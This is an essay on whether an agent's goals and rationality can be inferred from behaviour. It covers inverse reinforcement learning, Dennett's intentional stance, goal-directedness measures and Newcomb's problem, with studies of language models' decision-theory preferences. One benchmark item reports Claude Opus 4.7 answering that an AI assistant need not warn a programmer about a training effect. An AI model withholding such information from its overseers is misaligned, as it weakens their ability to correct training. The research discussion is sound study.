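An engineer from outside the project knows only that the dispatch system sent 60 doses by road on a day when the drone had a 0.7 chance of arriving. She hasn't seen the system's code, its settings or any of its other choices. At least four readings of this choice fit what she knows.

- The system values each extra dose less than the one before, as the square-root function does, so it chose rationally.
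- The system counts doses but believes the drone's chance is below the threshold of 0.6, so it chose rationally given its belief.
- The system counts doses and knows the odds, but it made a mistake.
- The system is trying to deliver as few doses as possible. The drone delivers 70 on average and the road only 60, so it chose rationally.

The obvious remedy is to watch the system for longer. The engineer could repeat the choice, then give the system audited flight records that put the chance at 0.7, and then records that put it at 0.5.

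| Reading | Same choice again | After records showing 0.7 | After records showing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of doses | Road | Road | Road |
| Low estimate of the drone | Road | Drone | Road |
| A mistake | Usually drone | Drone | Road |
| As few doses as possible | Road | Road | Drone |

Every row is different, so three tests seem to be enough, but only because the engineer has assumed that mistakes are rare and that the records change the system's beliefs as she intends. If she sees road, road, drone, she will conclude that the system's goal is to deliver as few doses as possible. A system whose goal is to deliver as many as possible, but which gets every comparison backwards, would make the same three choices.

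### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. The usual methods assume that the person acts optimally or nearly so, and Armstrong and Mindermann examine what happens without that assumption.

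Let π be the agent's policy. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

They put the observer in the best possible position. She already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so she can predict every action, and further watching would teach her nothing. Even so, they prove that:

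For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Let p be the planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call this proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone can't rule out any goal.

Some ambiguity about rewards, such as their scale, is harmless. Watching an agent in many different environments can remove other ambiguities if the agent acts optimally in all of them. But here the observer also doesn't know how competent the agent is.

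This matters most for a machine that is supposed to help. Suppose an assistant has to choose between road and drone on someone's behalf and can't exclude any reward function. If it picks the road, the person's true reward might be −1 for the road and 1 for the drone, which would make the loss as large as possible. Tossing a coin would halve the worst-case expected loss, and no method can do better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

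### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to build three particular explanations for any policy. Let π be the rule "send the drone if its chance exceeds 0.775, and otherwise use the road", which is how the square-root system behaves.

| Pair | Reward | Planner | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Zero for everything | Follows π whatever the reward | It can't go wrong, because nothing matters to it |
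| (p_g, R_π) | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | It is perfectly rational |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | It goes wrong every time |

They call these pairs *degenerate*, since nobody would seriously offer them as accounts of what an agent wants. But each one reproduces the policy exactly, so even a complete record of behaviour is compatible both with the system never making a mistake and with it making the worst available choice at every step.

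### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that this measure favours the wrong pairs.

If a planner and a reward function fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward produces that policy. This takes only one short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines, such as "return 1 if the action matches π", so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

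A sensible pair for a human being would have to contain more. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for things, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair has to specify how strong the bias is in each case, because the policy shows what people pay but not which part of it is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones.

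They offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible pair might be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because the policy is complicated too. For the dispatch system, "maximise the expected square root of doses" is a very short program that generates all of its choices. The degenerate pairs would have to include that program, or something like it, and then add a few lines.

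Their argument about opposite rewards doesn't rely on the conjecture. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If a sensible pairing of a goal and a way of choosing actions fits the behaviour, reversing both gives a pairing that fits equally well and has a description of nearly the same length. For example, a system that wants to deliver medicine and is good at it behaves the same as one that wants to withhold medicine and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.

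Even a slight difference in length could matter, because a few extra bits can make an explanation much less probable. But which of the two pairs is shorter depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this dependence, which universal priors share, and note that a language could be rigged so that the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign are short, but admit that "reasonable", like "natural" for universal machines, has no settled definition. They also consider penalising slow programs, and find that this doesn't remove the problem.

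### Normative assumptions

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from watching behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, concern which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One is that a clinic's dispatch system probably isn't trying to withhold medicine. Another is that mistakes are rare, which the engineer had to assume to use her table.

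People don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people in 1974 about Allais's bets. People disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

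Programmers have to make such assumptions explicit. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often and that their errors are random. This assumption fails when people make the same error repeatedly. If someone misses the last bus every Friday, a program that relies on it might infer that she prefers to walk home.

Later work makes the choice of assumption look more important. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports a theorem that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to a wrong reward function. In some settings with a continuous range of actions, even a tiny error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward. The paper's method learns how behaviour relates to reward from examples where the reward is already known. This avoids choosing a planner by hand, but somebody still has to determine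 the rewards in the examples.

Economists take a related approach. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an observer can identify the reward exactly if she knows of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For the dispatch system, she might assume that leaving all the vehicles in the garage always has an expected reward of zero. The assumption is modest, but it concerns the reward directly, and she couldn't confirm it just by watching the vehicles.

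### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead starts by asking whether treating something as having goals helps us predict it. As *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) explains, we take the *intentional stance* towards a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it and predicting that it will act rationally given them.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post, quotes Dennett's instructions for taking that stance. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. The dispatch system exists to supply a clinic, so it ought to want medicine to arrive. It has flight records, so it ought to believe that the drone has a 0.7 chance of getting through. We would probably predict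 that it will send the drone, and we would have to revise some part of our reasoning when it uses the road.

The alternatives are the *physical stance*, in which the observer predicts behaviour from the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, in which the observer predicts it from what something is built to do. Most people take the design stance towards a lift. They expect it to go to the fourth floor because they pressed 4, without considering how the motor works or attributing beliefs to the lift.

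According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict by taking the intentional stance is an intentional system, whatever is inside it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had already said that something counts as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. But he also thought that an observer who refuses to take the stance misses something real, which suggests that goals do not exist only in the observer's mind.

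Dennett (1981), in *True believers*, imagines an Earthling competing with a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. The Earthling overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to buy wine on his way home with his boss, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, after a colossal calculation, but to him the Earthling's success looks like a miracle. Dennett concludes, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that some patterns in human affairs persist through all sorts of physical disturbances, and that we describe those patterns when we talk about beliefs and desires.

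The stance makes it harder to judge whether a system is rational. If the engineer attributed a goal to the system because that goal would make its behaviour sensible, she can't then claim to have discovered that it behaved sensibly. She can identify a choice as a mistake only by comparing it with other choices that her reading gets right, and one trip gives her none to compare. If the system had made 500 trips as a dose-counter would, a single road trip at odds of 0.7 would look like a mistake.

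Predictive success can eliminate some of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs when the observer has seen only part of the behaviour. Someone who has watched 50 trips can use the square-root reading to predict the fifty-first. She can't use the pair (p_g, R_π) to predict it, because she has to know what the system will do before she can write down the reward. But a pair and its opposite imply the same behaviour on every possible trip, so no prediction can separate them.

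### Boundary, source, goal and adaptivity

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They adapt an earlier definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying each of these conditions requires a choice.

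The observer assumes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr discussed a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could include all the layers of a neural network in the agent, or only the last few. The choice affects quantities such as the agent's best policy, and it can also affect whether we judge the agent rational. Suppose a module in the dispatch system reads flight records that imply a chance of 0.7 but outputs 0.5, and the rest of the system then picks the road. If we count the module as part of the agent, the agent misread its evidence, but if we count it as part of the surroundings, the agent chose well given a bad figure.

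A system is the source of its actions only if it does more than respond passively to outside forces. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall collapsing under a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues cite a method for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. The modeller chooses the variables, and the method can identify an agent under one reasonable choice but not under another.

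An observer can too easily attribute goals to things. We can say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such cases, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

Consider a dispatcher that uses the road whenever it is open and the drone otherwise. It is adaptive if that means changing its choice with the state of the road, but not if it means changing how it responds to the same conditions.

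Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to future work. The boundary seems to me the least troubling of the four choices. People who draw it differently may be talking about different things, as when one person asks whether a company acted rationally and another asks about its finance department. Disagreements about the goal are harder to explain this way, because two observers can mean exactly the same machine and still attribute different goals to it.

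### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. It defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the system's behaviour well by supposing that it is optimising that function.

They don't require the system to be good at it. For a single decision, they use a family of predictions in which the probability of option d in situation s is:

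π_β(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / sum of exp(β × EU(d′, s)) over all options d′

Here β measures competence. At zero, the system chooses at random, and as β grows, it picks the best option more and more reliably. If β is negative, it favours the worse options. Of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, the one in this family is the most random, or has *maximum entropy*, so the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is:

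MEG = average log π_β(choice), at the best-fitting β − log(1 / number of options)

In their main example, a mouse smells cheese to the left or right and can go either way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, using natural logarithms. Predicting each direction with 50% probability gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

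We can apply this to a dispatcher that knows whether the drone's chance today is 0.5 or 0.9. The two kinds of day are equally common. The table shows how goal-directed several dispatchers are towards the number of doses.

| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Road on bad days, drone on good days | 0.69 |
| Drone on bad days, road on good days | 0.69 |
| Always road | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin | 0 |

A dispatcher that always minimises doses gets the same score as one that always maximises them, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. They reason that both patterns are equally unlikely to be accidents, and suggest adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. The dispatcher that always uses the road would then score −0.11, because it gains ten doses on bad days but loses thirty on good ones.

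The measure has some attractive properties. Multiplying the utilities by a constant doesn't affect the score, and a system scores zero for anything it can't influence. An observer with no particular goal in mind can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score.

She still has to choose which variables the goal may involve. If she includes the system's own actions, the dispatcher that always uses the road scores the full 0.69 for the goal of using the road, which is the degenerate pair (p_g, R_π) again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals in terms of outcomes, and they note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. Their rule is sensible, but it is also a normative assumption. Conversely, a system may score low because it is pursuing something the observer didn't think to include.

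One of their experiments shows how the score can lead an observer to the wrong goal. An agent had to reach a target area at the edge of a grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even a perfect agent scored lower for its true goal, because more policies would succeed. But the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it scored highly for a narrower goal that included only those squares.

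### Is the score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such measure is objective. Much of their argument concerns how finely we should describe a goal. When a mouse goes after a piece of cheese, does it want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry? Would it settle for cream cheese, or for cheese tomorrow? They see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with a further condition added.

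They also object that the measure treats the system as the only agent in its environment. If two mice are after the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, including whether it is bluffing. The number of calculations needed to model this grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They think that examining a system's internal workings doesn't solve the problem. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a goal may depend on something outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for anything yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

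Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the relation between a system and the model an observer uses to study it, not a property of the system alone. They accept that such scores can be useful in practice, and recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

Experiments can answer some of these questions. We can offer the mouse a lemon to find out whether it wants cheese or yellow things. We can switch off the scanner at the clinic to find out whether the dispatch system's goal is doses delivered or doses scanned. No finite set of tests will cover every possible refinement of a goal, but the same is true of most scientific hypotheses. The experiment with the 1,000 networks is also limited, because a classifier that fails on a network's raw weights might succeed on its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

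More importantly, a relation can be objective. A car's speed depends on a reference frame, but everyone who measures it relative to the road should get the same answer. Similarly, once we have fixed the variables and the candidate utility functions, the dispatcher that always uses the road scores 0.11 no matter who calculates it.

### Some frames predict better than others

Abel and colleagues call the observer's choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that observers might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power. They leave the comparison of such principles to further research. If one of these principles works, the choice isn't arbitrary, though it still depends on the observer wanting good predictions.

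The principle works in easy cases. If a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20°, it should run the heating for longer when someone opens a window. A broken thermostat's output won't change, so we predict it better by assuming that it is stuck than that it wants the room at 20°. Assuming that a rock wants to convince us it is a rock gives us no predictions beyond those we can already make from physics.

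Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask whether an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new environment. They assume that she knows the system's goal, that the system always does what it thinks best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its usual environment. Even with these generous assumptions, she can predict its behaviour only to a limited extent.

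In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between two treatments whose outcomes also depend on the patient's blood pressure. Hospitals then start using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The observer has data about people who had that level naturally, but not about how everyone else would respond if a drug gave it to them. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree about everything in the original data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Nothing in the system's past behaviour shows which model it has, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

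Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which the observer can rule out at least one action in a new situation. Roughly, this is easier if that situation was already common in the old environment. They prove that the observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. So an observer who predicts behaviour successfully can rule out many readings of it, but several may remain, and these may give different predictions in the new situations where we most need one.

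No behaviour can rule out a pair without also ruling out its opposite, which bears directly on whether rationality is relative. If one observer adopts the pair and another adopts its opposite, they agree about everything the system would ever do, but one calls it perfectly rational and the other calls it hopelessly irrational. They also disagree about what the system wants. If there is a fact about that beyond its behaviour, at least one of them is mistaken. Otherwise, this is the best case so far for saying that a verdict of rationality can depend on the observer.

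### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest in an appendix that the missing facts might be in the agent's algorithm. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could hold except four tens, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

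If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half. That would suggest she is motivated by money. Or it might estimate the chance from Bob's manner and call when the chance is below a half, which would suggest she is motivated by love. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we can draw these conclusions only if the variables in the algorithm mean what they seem to mean.

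Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a complete text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was much worse at locating walls.

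On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model often acted sensibly on a false belief about where things were, as the dispatch system did on the engineer's second reading.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong map will match some wrong moves by luck. Overall, the real grid accounted for more of the moves than the reconstructed map did. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they used only the probe's best guess for each position. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed map matched the moves better than the real grid did, though extra candidates also make a match easier to get. Altering the activations in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the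 map, had no effect on the model's moves, so they haven't shown that the map causes those moves.

In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. That would explain the behaviour, but it leaves the engineer's question of whether to call it a bias in the planner or a second goal in the reward.

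For an ordinary program, the engineer's problem is much easier. A stored probability of 0.5 in the dispatch system is good evidence for the low-estimate reading, while a stored 0.7 and a square-root function are good evidence for diminishing value. Suppose she also finds an instruction to choose the option with the highest v, where v is the expected square root of doses. Someone could still insist that v measures what the system is trying to avoid, and that it fails every time. Nothing in the code refutes this, so to reject it she has to assume that a quantity a system reliably increases is more likely to be its goal than something it is trying to avoid. Without that assumption, no one could use a goal to predict what anyone would do.

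## Whether one set of norms is correct for every assessor

Suppose the engineer knows a system's goal, the probabilities it assigns and its attitude to risk, and her colleagues agree with her about all three. Could they still disagree about whether it chose rationally?

They could if the system faced Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist who devised it. The system wants as much money as possible. A transparent box in front of it holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The system can take the opaque box alone (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). Yesterday a woman predicted its choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the system to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Her predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice the system makes, and the system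 knows all this. She might only need to run a copy of a program to predict it this well, though it is hard to imagine anyone predicting a person so accurately.

### One box or two

One engineer multiplies each amount by its probability:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

She concludes that the system should one-box. Her colleague points out that the million is either already in the box or not. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Since the system gets $1,000 more either way, he concludes that it should two-box. Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, remarks that the solution seems obvious to both sides, and wonders how the debate can ever end if people disagree about the basics.

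The usual formula multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the option, and the engineers read "given the option" differently. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability that a state of the world obtains if one learns that the system chose the option. *Causal decision theory* ignores whatever the choice would merely reveal, and counts only what it would bring about. If the states S are things the choice can't influence, such as what is in the box, the formulas for an option A are:

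Evidential: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Causal: EU(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Let q be the system's probability, before it chooses, that the million is there. Under the causal formula, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The evidential formula uses a probability of 0.99 for the million if the system one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

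The two theories agree on most decisions. Sending the drone neither changes the wind nor gives any evidence about it, so both formulas give 70 doses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem as a conflict between expected utility maximisation and *dominance*, the principle that one should choose an option that is better in every state. This description assumes the evidential formula. On the causal formula, two-boxing also has the higher expected utility, so there is no conflict.

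According to Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, evidential decision theory tells you to perform the act that gives you the best distribution over outcomes. Causal decision theory tells you to do this while holding fixed whatever is outside your control. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz notes that causal decision theorists have to say, awkwardly, that a rational agent sometimes chooses a less desirable act when a more desirable one is available. He grants that the evidential account looks more plausible on the face of it.

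The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, *functional decision theory*. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the rational decision is the output that would lead to the best results. If the predictor ran a copy of the system's program, her copy computed the same function, so the system should choose as if it were settling both outputs, and should therefore one-box.

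### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If a thousand systems one-box and a thousand two-box, about 990 of the one-boxers will get $1 million and about 990 of the two-boxers will get $1,000. In the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, defenders of one-boxing ask why two-boxers end up with less money if two-boxing is rational.

David Lewis replied in 1981 that two-boxers never had a choice between a million dollars and a thousand. The opaque box was already empty for nearly all of them when they chose, and they took all the money there was. In his view, the one-boxers are rich because someone rewarded them in advance for a disposition to choose irrationally, and every one of them passed up $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had similarly argued in 1978 that irrational people will do well if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and pays handsomely for it.

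This reply is consistent, but a one-boxer has little reason to accept it, and Lewis himself thought the exchange ended in a standoff.

Two-boxers can also use the taunt against evidential decision theory. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts the million in the second only if she expects the system to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Once the system sees the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about what the box contains, so it should take both boxes under both evidential and causal decision theory. But systems that would leave the $1,000 behind end up richer on average. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains that defenders of functional decision theory therefore call leaving it rational, since they judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

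In the original problem, a system that follows evidential decision theory would even pay not to look inside the opaque box, although looking can't change what is in it. If the system looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. Its expected payoff is $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

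### Can we just see which theory performs best?

Caspar Oesterheld has argued that we can't compare decision theories by testing them, the way engineers usually compare methods, because people who disagree about the theories also disagree about how to score them. He suspects that choosing a performance measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, since each plausible measure corresponds to a plausible theory.

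| Measure | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of systems that make this choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Winnings if we change only the choice, when the million is there with probability q | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| Average winnings if we install a program that makes this choice, before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The first measure is the evidential formula, and the second is the causal one. The third looks more neutral, since even a causal decision theorist can use it: installing a program before the prediction affects what the predictor puts in the box.

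Ben Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality*, a 2019 forum post, distinguishes the question of what an agent should do from the question of which algorithm to install in it. Suppose a causal decision theorist is choosing an algorithm for an AI system that will face many Newcomb problems and can't modify itself. Garfinkel thinks it's safe to say that she won't recommend one that always does what her theory says it should. She can consistently hold that the designer was rational to build a one-boxer and that the one-boxer chooses irrationally every time, because the designer and the system face different decisions.

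*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes decision theorists, as Oesterheld did, for ranking theories without specifying an objective measure. It proposes measuring the expected utility of following each theory in an explicit causal model of the problem. This makes the comparison precise, and anyone who accepts the model can check it. A two-boxer could accept every number and still object that the measure ranks theories by which dispositions are beneficial to have.

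To use a measure of this kind, we must also decide what else changes along with the theory. Garfinkel gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Which algorithm performs best depends on whether we imagine giving a new algorithm to one player or to both.

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to build, for any given theory, a problem in which it does worse than some rival. In a crude version, a predictor gives a million dollars to everyone except followers of functional decision theory. We could object that the followers and the others face different problems, since only the others are offered the million. Skalse considers a response along these lines and warns that it affects how we compare theories in Newcomb's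 problem. By the same reasoning, one-boxers and two-boxers mostly face boxes with different contents, as Lewis argued.

### What language models answer

Two copies of a language model can easily face a problem with the same structure. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes two market stalls selling the same goods, each run by an instance of the same model with the same instructions. If both hold their prices, each earns 1 point. If both slash them, each earns 0. If only one slashes its prices, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

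Causal decision theory recommends slashing because it earns one more point whatever the other stall does. But copies with the same instructions will probably choose alike, so under evidential decision theory holding is worth about 1 and slashing about 0. Functional decision theory also recommends holding.

In 2024, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and their co-authors published a set of questions about problems like these. Some test whether a model understands the theories, and others test which one it favours. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

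Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, Cooper thinks functional and evidential decision theory agree, so a preference for functional decision theory would not explain the model's answers. Another 16 responses came from questions that also test something else. In one of these questions, an AI assistant notices that a training program will push an agent towards causal decision theory, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but a model could easily give it without having any view about Newcomb's problem.

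Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour instead, by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and telling each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. As the similarity score rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, which they reached at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, usually on causal grounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. The models that cooperated mostly explained their choice as the best one for themselves, and seldom appealed to the common good.

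Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium* to capture this reasoning. In this equilibrium, everyone follows a strategy s, and no player would gain by switching to another strategy s′, assuming that each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps to s. If b is 0, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing alone. If b is 1, s must give the players the best result they can get by all acting alike. For the two stalls, holding is an equilibrium when b is at least 0.5, because a stall that switched to slashing would then expect 0 × b + 2 × (1 − b), which is no more than the 1 it gets by holding. A causal decision theorist would refuse to use any b above 0 here, however similar the players were.

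Agreement among the most capable models does not settle whether one set of norms is correct for every assessor. In the Kimi study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named functional decision theory as correct in 100 out of 100 answers. But repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions, and the study shows how easily training can shift a model's answers.

The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas like the market stalls. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose eight answers hold and eight slash. Each answer that holds averages about −0.07 and each that slashes about 1.07, so training makes slashing more likely. If this continued until every copy slashed, each would score 0, though each would have scored 1 if all had held.

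After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked an open-ended question. On the 2024 benchmark's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way. The scoring rule evaluates each action while holding the other copies' actions fixed, as the causal measure does. The model apparently learned the theory behind that measure, though the researchers had simplified the setting to make the effect easy to observe.

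### Standards that belong to the reasoner

Newcomb's problem is one case of a general dispute about whether any norms of reasoning are correct for everybody. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich asked why we should want our beliefs to be true. A belief is a state of the brain, and it is true or false only under some mapping from such states to claims about the world. We inherited the mapping we use, but others are possible and would make different beliefs "true" in a slightly different sense. Stich saw no good reason to value truth under the inherited mapping for its own sake.

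Truth isn't always useful either. In one of Stich's examples, a man has a true belief about when his flight leaves, catches it, and dies when it crashes. A single crash proves little, since true beliefs about flight times usually get people where they want to go, but the example shows that we would need a reason to care about truth. The obvious reason is that truth generally helps us get other things we want. Stich concluded that we should judge ways of reasoning directly by how well they serve what the reasoner values. Reasoning that is good for one person may then be bad for someone who has different values or lives somewhere else.

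The psychologist Shira Elqayam defended a related view in 2012, which she called *grounded rationality*. Theories of bounded rationality allow for limits that all people share, such as a small working memory. Elqayam also allows for differences between individuals and cultures. For example, Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett reported in 1999 that American students who read two conflicting claims tended to side more firmly with the more plausible one, while Chinese students tended to find some merit in both. A psychologist who judges one group less rational because it reasons differently from the other has assumed the standard she needed to defend. Elqayam recommends describing how people reason in their own context and judging their reasoning by how well it serves their goals there.

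Both views, like Foley's, take the standard from the reasoner rather than the judge. They therefore make rationality agent-dependent, though people often call them relativism.

The system's values also don't settle Newcomb's problem. Everyone agrees that the system values money, but one-boxing is correlated with being rich, while two-boxing causes the system to have an extra $1,000, so it is unclear which choice "serves" its values. Until that is settled, we can't use Stich's standard to judge which choice is rational. The same problem would arise for any standard that tells us to do whatever achieves our goals.

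### Gibbard's expressivism

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard gives an expressivist account of such disputes. An engineer who says that two-boxing is rational is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit it, not reporting a fact about two-boxing or describing her own psychology. She is taking a position on what to do, much as someone does when making a plan.

On a crude version of this view, "you should two-box" means "Hurrah for two-boxing!", but then it is hard to say what "it's not true that you should either one-box or two-box" means. Garfinkel mentions sentences of this form as a problem for naive theories.

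Gibbard's answer uses pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a complete description of the facts and n is a complete system of norms. A factual statement rules out every pair whose w makes it false. "Two-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem" rules out every pair whose n forbids two-boxing. A mixed statement such as "if the predictor ran a copy, one-boxing is rational" rules out every pair in which w includes the copy and n forbids one-boxing. "Not" and "or" then work on sets of pairs in the usual way. Two people disagree if their statements together rule out every pair.

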